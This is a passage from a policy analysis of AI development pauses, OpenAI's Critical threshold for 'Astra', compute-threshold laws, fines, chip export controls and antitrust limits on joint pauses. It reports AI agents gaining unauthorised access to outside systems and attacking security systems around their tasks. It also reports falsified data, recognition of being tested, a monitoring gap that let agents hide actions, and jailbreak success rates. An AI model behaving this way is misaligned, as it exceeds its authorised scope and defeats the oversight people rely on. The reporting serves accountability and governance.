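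The exit condition was that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk, but the framework gives no number. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, a large improvement over the 59 percent refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only protection and each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried five times would still have about a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automated filters and restricts risky accounts, which should lower that figure, but a reader of the framework can't tell what level would have been too high.

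OpenAI could have set a clearer exit condition by naming a required result in advance, such as 99 percent refusal on a test that an outside organisation writes and runs. Developers might then train their models to pass that particular test, but outsiders would know whether OpenAI had met its own condition, which they cannot know when the condition is "sufficient".

OpenAI wrote a firmer rule for individual alarms. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. By contrast, many of the nuclear regulator's staff wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown of the Davis-Besse plant. OpenAI has no comparable deadline or burden of proof for deciding whether to resume development of a Critical model.

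### Whether the line held

There is a good case that OpenAI kept to its Critical threshold. Without using the escape clause, it delayed its most important product, put its largest planned training run on hold and restricted the functions that worried it most. It later withheld a newer model. The threshold seems to meet the definition of a binding limit for at least some Astra work, which OpenAI paused as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability.

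But OpenAI did not fully "halt further development". It paused the work that fell short of new security requirements, continued smaller-scale training, and restarted the large run four days before the formal designation. OpenAI can argue that the promise required a halt only until it had specified Critical safeguards, which it may have done internally during August. A complete halt would also have stopped it from training Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so the rule was probably too broad as written. An exception for safety work would have addressed that problem more openly than a selective pause.

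The more serious weakness is that OpenAI has not published a standard for Critical safeguards in the framework, which gives examples only for High. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When Astra reached Critical, the April 2025 version still applied, and OpenAI had said only that it would revise that version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026, although it has described new procedures elsewhere. It therefore judged Astra's safeguards against a standard that outsiders could not read.

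Of the seven forms of erosion, this comes closest to reinterpretation. The framework kept the words "halt further development," but in practice they came to mean pausing selected work until management was satisfied. The threshold gave management a bright-line rule for starting precautions but only a standard for ending them.

### What outside testers found

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to behave as its developers intend. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

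Outside results are less reassuring than the perfect result in OpenAI's own test. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which Astra turned to supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. In a minority of cases, Astra did so even when the task's scope was explicit.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident and had trained Astra with particular attention to respecting security restrictions. A model can improve on a familiar kind of test and still behave badly in a different one. Futurum Group also cites results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data much less often than Sol but was much more likely to recognise in its reasoning that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test.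 Regulators found the same problem with Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. It is unclear whether any of the weaknesses remained on 1 September, when OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to judge that Astra was safe to release.

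Outside testing gave the public a way to question OpenAI's judgment, but the testers could not delay the release. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside tests and how much weight to give the results. In Gujarat, independent checks made auditors more honest partly because the factories did not choose or pay them.

### Incidents and rules

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside systems without authorisation, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents seem to explain more of the pauses than the Critical threshold does.

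| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Apparent main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet (after the July incident) | In stages | Hugging Face incident |
| Astra work below the new security requirements (7 August) | In stages | Possible Critical capability |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release (announced 18 August) | After two weeks | Hugging Face incident, with Astra's abilities adding urgency |
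| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements, after both developments |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models (September) | 1 October | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | More time needed to meet safety standards |

OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its 1 September post, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Neither post gives the exact dates of the pause, so it may have begun before anyone at OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical.

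The threshold also gave no warning of the July incident. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High in cybersecurity, which is below Critical. Silicon Valley Bank similarly failed without triggering the rule that would have made regulators act. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests the main gap was in protecting internal research.

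Anthropic's record also suggests that incidents were the main cause of the pauses. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Six months before that post, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, whereas OpenAI still had a rule requiring a halt, yet both stopped some work that summer. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the similarity makes it harder to attribute most of OpenAI's restraint to its rule.

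A developer can also pause without an incident or a binding promise, as Anthropic did in November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei would extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January, while smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic, like OpenAI, decides for itself when it has done enough.

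Restraint that depends on recent incidents may not last. John Coffee's account of financial regulation suggests that caution will weaken as people forget what prompted it. A threshold can still apply once the incidents are forgotten, unless the company has rewritten it.

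## Thresholds and prohibitions in AI law

OpenAI decided for itself when Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A law could take that decision away from the developer, and several AI laws now set precise numerical thresholds. But so far, a developer that crosses one of these thresholds may keep training its model, though it has to test the model, manage the risks and report on them.

### What the thresholds trigger

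The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in under three days and the Californian one in about 29.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the AI Office, part of the European Commission, within two weeks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than expected for one above the threshold, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines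 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, sets out two layers of duties. Every developer above the law's threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. None of these duties stops a training run or a release unless the developer's own framework requires it.

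The AI Act comes closer to imposing a halt, since the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But the Act doesn't set a level of danger at which the Commission must use these powers. American regulators had similar discretion over banks on their watch lists, and they often used it late or not at all.

### How a fixed number ages

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, also explains that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that the link between compute and capability weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

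The table shows how much computation a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would need in later years.

| Years from now | If efficiency improves threefold a year | If it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Anthropic's example of a normal year of AI progress assumed a threefold gain. At that rate, the training compute needed for a capability that starts at California's threshold falls below it immediately and below Europe's after about two years and a month. At a sixfold annual gain, it falls below Europe's in less than 16 months.

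As the computation needed to train a model falls, new developers can also enter the field. A company with only 1,000 of the chips described above would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. Three years later, it could train an equally capable model in three and a half months, or in 13 days at the faster rate.

These figures leave out gains made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can afterward train the model with reinforcement learning, connect it to tools, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such improvements were each worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, usually at less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A fivefold gain would cut the three-year figures in the table to 7.4 × 10^23 and 9.3 × 10^22.

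SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its compute threshold, but not the computation a model uses when it answers. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) raises the further problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. If training took 10^26 operations for the large model and 10^24 for the small one, the small model's own training would fall below both SB 53's threshold and the EU's, although the model might have gained much of the large one's ability.

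This matters less for the largest developers, because they keep increasing the computation they use and so stay above the threshold. The models that escape it come from developers behind them. Crossing the threshold mostly leads to paperwork and testing, so setting it too high or too low does limited damage. Policy drift would matter far more for a hard cap at the same number, which would forbid training above it.

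### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that a law should apply to developers that spend above a certain amount on AI research, regardless of the resources used to train any single model. A large developer then could not escape its duties by making a model more efficient.

SB 53's revenue test is a partial version of this idea. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a framework. The law's penalty clause also applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. A spending test would cover that start-up, but it would miss a cheaply trained model from a small company, which is the case that most worries critics of compute thresholds.

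A capability test would target dangerous capabilities directly. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That clause would have covered models with that capability even at the lower compute levels in the table. However, it required a judgment about what a model "could reasonably be expected" to do, which a count of operations does not. A developer may also learn what a model can do only after training it.

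After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the capability clause with a $100 million cost floor. A model was covered only if it exceeded both the compute line and the cost floor, so cheaper chips would have narrowed the bill's coverage. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computation falls 30 percent a year. After three years, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a model with nearly three times the original amount of computation without the model being covered.

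The third remedy is to let officials change the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the European threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can do this itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Europe's arrangement suits a fast-moving technology better. But it resembles the one that let the Federal Reserve keep raising its revenue cap, because officials who can lower a threshold as algorithms become more efficient can also raise it to please developers.

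### What happened to the harder duties

California and New York both considered banning the release of some models. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

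Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The definition had not changed much, so it cannot fully explain the veto. The duties had changed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice in the meantime, and the Legislature drew on their report, which favoured transparency.

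The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

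| Proposal | Hard duty | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | No release of unreasonably risky models, plus outside audits | Nothing; a year later, SB 53 required published frameworks and reports |
| RAISE Act, New York | No release of unreasonably risky models | Published frameworks and incident reports |

Neither ban was a bright-line rule. A numerical threshold determined which models the law covered, but whether a company had to withhold a covered model depended on the meaning of "unreasonable." That uncertainty gave developers good reason to oppose both bans. A ban on releasing models that failed a specified test would have been more predictable, but no test available in 2024 or 2025 was good enough to write into a statute.

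### Europe's delay and its bans

The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Those duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

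Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the law aims to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged problems in implementing the original Act. One problem was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, so they would have had to comply without knowing in detail what was required. Delaying the requirements also saved companies money, whether or not they needed more time.

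The Omnibus kept the Act's existing bans and added to them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, counts ten prohibited practices, up from eight. The new bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their start date as 2 December 2026. The original eight include exploiting people's age or disability to manipulate them. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a wider role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, so it did not simply loosen the Act.

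The bans probably survived because they cost leading developers little. A company can stop its model from producing such images and still sell it for everything else. The victims are also easy to identify and sympathise with, and few businesses want to defend the practice in public. All ten bans concern what people do with AI, and none forbids developers to build models above a given level of capability, which would conflict with the race between them.

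California's newest laws follow a similar pattern. In 2026 the state enacted SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots, and SB 867, on toys that contain chatbots (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Both deal with particular products and with children, a group most voters want to protect.

### A framework the company may rewrite

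SB 53's most important innovation is to make a developer's framework legally binding. California's attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its own policy, whereas before 2026 the company risked only its reputation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who report dangers.

But the company writes the framework and may change it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official can reject the justification. Suppose a developer's framework requires a pause once a model passes a certain test, and in March managers see that the next model will probably pass it in April. They can legally release the model in April if they first delete the pause and explain that rivals are ahead.

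A company can also keep its stronger promises in a policy that the law does not cover. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a commentary that draws on the work of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. That framework lists levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. By Gallagher's account, the law did not cover the policy that Anthropic changed seven weeks into the law's first year, when it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI also handles its legal duties in a separate document.

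Companies have some reason to promise less in a legally binding policy, even if they mean to keep their voluntary promises. If the law requires a company to follow every detail of an ambitious policy, small slips, such as Anthropic running tests three days late, become possible violations. A required minimum would remove the incentive to promise less than that minimum.

According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball considers the law's lack of prescription a strength because legislators do not know enough to write a good minimum standard. She proposes that independent experts, supervised by a federal regulator, write the standards instead of legislators or developers, as they already do with accounting rules for American companies.

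Illinois's audit duty addresses a different weakness in SB 53, which makes a large developer describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire any. An audit can establish whether a company followed its framework, provided that the company cannot choose a lenient auditor as the Gujarat factories did, but it cannot make a weak framework stricter.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

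The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

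OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's argument that its framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

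Critics disputed both points. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, found the same documents unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company settled the ambiguity in its own favour in the report that announced the release. If companies may do this, the duty to comply with a published framework loses much of its force. A rule requiring the safeguards whenever the rating is High would have been a bright line, but the added condition about autonomy turned it into a standard that only OpenAI could apply.

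California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have tested that in court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state has taken no publicly known action over GPT-5.3-Codex. This does not mean OpenAI complied with the law, and other developers still have no official answer on how freely they may interpret their own words.

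### Older laws reach further

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face incident, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims, one under a law against unfair business practices and the other under public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine about conduct that endangers a community.

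The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld details of incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major developer had found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

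SB 53's definitions may help explain why the state put these older laws first. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack. An autonomous cyberattack counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The remaining possibility covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state might be able to prove that, but a company could dispute every part of it. A law that covered any unauthorised access to an outside computer would have left less to dispute.

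In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states demanded that OpenAI stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it had them under control. They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general later sought a court order to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it. In November several advocacy groups sought court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

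Such an order could stop a developer, which no compute threshold does. But courts act case by case, after the harm or close to it. An order against OpenAI alone would also leave its rivals free to continue, so OpenAI could make the same complaint about unilateral restraint that Anthropic made about its own promise.

### What a fine is worth

The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic was earning $81 billion a year in late October 2026, so the largest fine equaled about six and a half minutes of its revenue. Fines for several violations at once would still be small relative to that revenue.

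Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $81 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $2.43 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Skipping a required safeguard might let the company release a model a month earlier. If the delay would have lost it more than 36 percent of that month's $6.75 billion in revenue, the company would come out ahead even after paying the maximum fine. This calculation overstates the gain because it ignores the cost of serving customers, but it also assumes that the company is certain to be caught.

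Fast growth also weakens the percentage cap, because the Act bases it on turnover from the previous financial year. If a company's turnover grows from $20 billion to $100 billion in a year, its maximum fine is 3 percent of the earlier figure, or $600 million, which is 0.6 percent of its current turnover. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026. The ceiling for banned practices is 7 percent.

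SB 1047 instead based its penalty on the cost of the computation used to train the model, with a limit of 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that used $1 billion of computing to train a model could have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. That is well below the European maximum for a large company but 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

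California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which fits the simple race model's finding that taking away the prize deters better than a fixed fine.

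### Federal law

The United States had a national compute threshold for 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. No developer had to stop training a model while the order was in force.

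Trump has since tried to limit what states can do. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and that in September 2026 he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state laws without replacing them with any federal requirement for safety frameworks. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force. But by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a single act of Congress could end it.

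In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter federal bill, an example of what a real stopping rule might look like. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without taking part in a government testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Unlike SB 53's fine, this one would grow with the length of the offence, but a year at the minimum rate would total $365 million, less than two days of revenue at Anthropic's October rate. Congress has not passed the bill.

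### Limits on chip exports

American limits on selling AI chips to China have faced commercial pressure for longer than any limit on developers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

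Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions for restriction, one on processing score and the other on connection speed. The company cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing score unchanged and sold the chip in China as the A800. A year later the government dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a processing score of 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. The H20 was much slower at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them once trained. Edward Kane's cycle of restriction, avoidance and new restriction had occurred twice in little more than a year.

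In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could not sell. The government then loosened its restrictions. By August it had agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25 percent share. The H200's score of about 15,800 is more than three times the original threshold. A rule in January 2026 allowed officials to consider such sales case by case, which left approval to negotiation rather than a fixed threshold.

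Besides money, officials argued that access to American chips might keep Chinese developers dependent on them, instead of helping Chinese manufacturers catch up. Critics replied that the chips would strengthen the competitors that American developers cite when they resist limits at home. The policy could also change again. By November 2026, CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) carried a headline about new Commerce Department restrictions on selling AI chips abroad.

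The export-control threshold was easy to measure, and nobody disputed that Nvidia's A800 chip complied. Because the threshold was clear, Nvidia's engineers knew exactly what to change. A compute threshold that triggered costly duties would likewise encourage AI developers to stay below it, and they have more ways to do so than chip designers had.

### Erosion, revision and duties too new to judge

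The veto of SB 1047 and the changes to the RAISE Act show how hard it is to adopt a rule that could keep a leading model off the market. They are not examples of a limit eroding, because neither bill's ban ever took effect. The difficulty of adopting such a rule may matter more than how it would later weaken.

The chip limits are the clearest case of erosion. Nvidia got around the first version without breaking it, and officials later permitted sales that the rule had been written to prevent. If the Midas Project is right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI weakened its framework by reinterpreting it, but no court or regulator has found that it did.

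Europe's postponement is harder to classify. Delay can weaken limits, but missing standards are also a sensible reason to revise a timetable. If the standards are ready by the next deadline, in December 2027, and legislators postpone the duties again, missing standards will look less convincing as the explanation for the first postponement.

Most of the rest of AI law is too new to judge. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for about four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Companies have so far found these laws cheap to comply with, partly because the laws leave so much to their discretion. The first hard evidence will come when an official has to enforce a framework against a developer with a valuable model ready for release.

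## Proposals for one limit on all competitors

AI companies have often said that they could slow down if their competitors had to do the same. In the two-company example, a limit that binds both in practice puts neither at a disadvantage. The table lists proposals that would bind all the leading developers. Only the first is partly in operation, though some of the others copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades.

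| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What a violator loses | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | The companies | Evaluators whom the companies admit | Reputation | Anyone who does not sign |
| Industry body with legal powers | Its board, subject to a government agency | The body's own examiners | Money or, at worst, the right to operate | Small developers and those abroad |
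| Safety buffers | A regulator | The regulator, partly from company data | The freedom to expand | Small developers and those abroad |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, above a legal minimum | Insurers' inspectors | Cover, and with it the right to operate | Developers abroad, and damage above the policy limit |
| Treaty | Member governments | International inspectors | Access to chips and trade | Countries that do not join |

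### What the companies have done together

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. The letter therefore set no limit for companies to follow. It is better evidence of what the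 staff of rival companies fear than of what their employers would accept.

The government had already shown that it could hold back individual companies' models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Neither case set the same limit for all developers.

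In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would make an agreement. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training altogether, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

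Anthropic promised to take the first step, the only one it could take alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. In that case, the race would continue inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

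On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Under the terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. The terms also let Anthropic make METR remove information in a few predefined categories, but Anthropic can't block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosecurity group, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

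Amodei cites banking as a precedent for this arrangement, because supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. However, bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot replace them. Anthropic chose METR, and METR cannot order the company to do anything. Even supervisors with legal powers may act too slowly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

In a critical review, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also removed a good deal from the published version of METR's separate review of how fast the company was progressing. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according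 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means that competitors who agreed on a speed limit would have to trust the evaluator's word about one another.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to control its models' dangerous capabilities, have an internal team test the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could hire a strict evaluator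 and another a lenient one.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a limit, but the accord contains none.

### When a joint pause would be illegal

Companies that agreed on a limit might break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", whatever their justification. They normally treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal per se, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause the same way.

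The legal risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then stop work on similar models until the first developer had made its model safe enough. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assessed four versions of this scheme.

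| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract with one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| A law requires the pause | None |

A binding promise, a way of checking it and a penalty for cheating would make a pause more credible, but Felstead points out that they would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

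Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1978, when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. No court has decided such a case. A company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. A federal promise not to sue would not stop state attorneys general from suing.

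Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's public models, and this testing restricted nobody's output. The law also lets a company pause alone or ask Congress to require a pause, so it explains only part of the companies' inaction.

Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. He also suggests legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Under a federal law on joint research, courts apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face only single damages. Congress would have to go further to protect a pause, because agreeing to withhold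 a product is different from sharing a laboratory. Felstead wants any exception to be narrow so that companies can't use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that makes developers stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

### A waiting period

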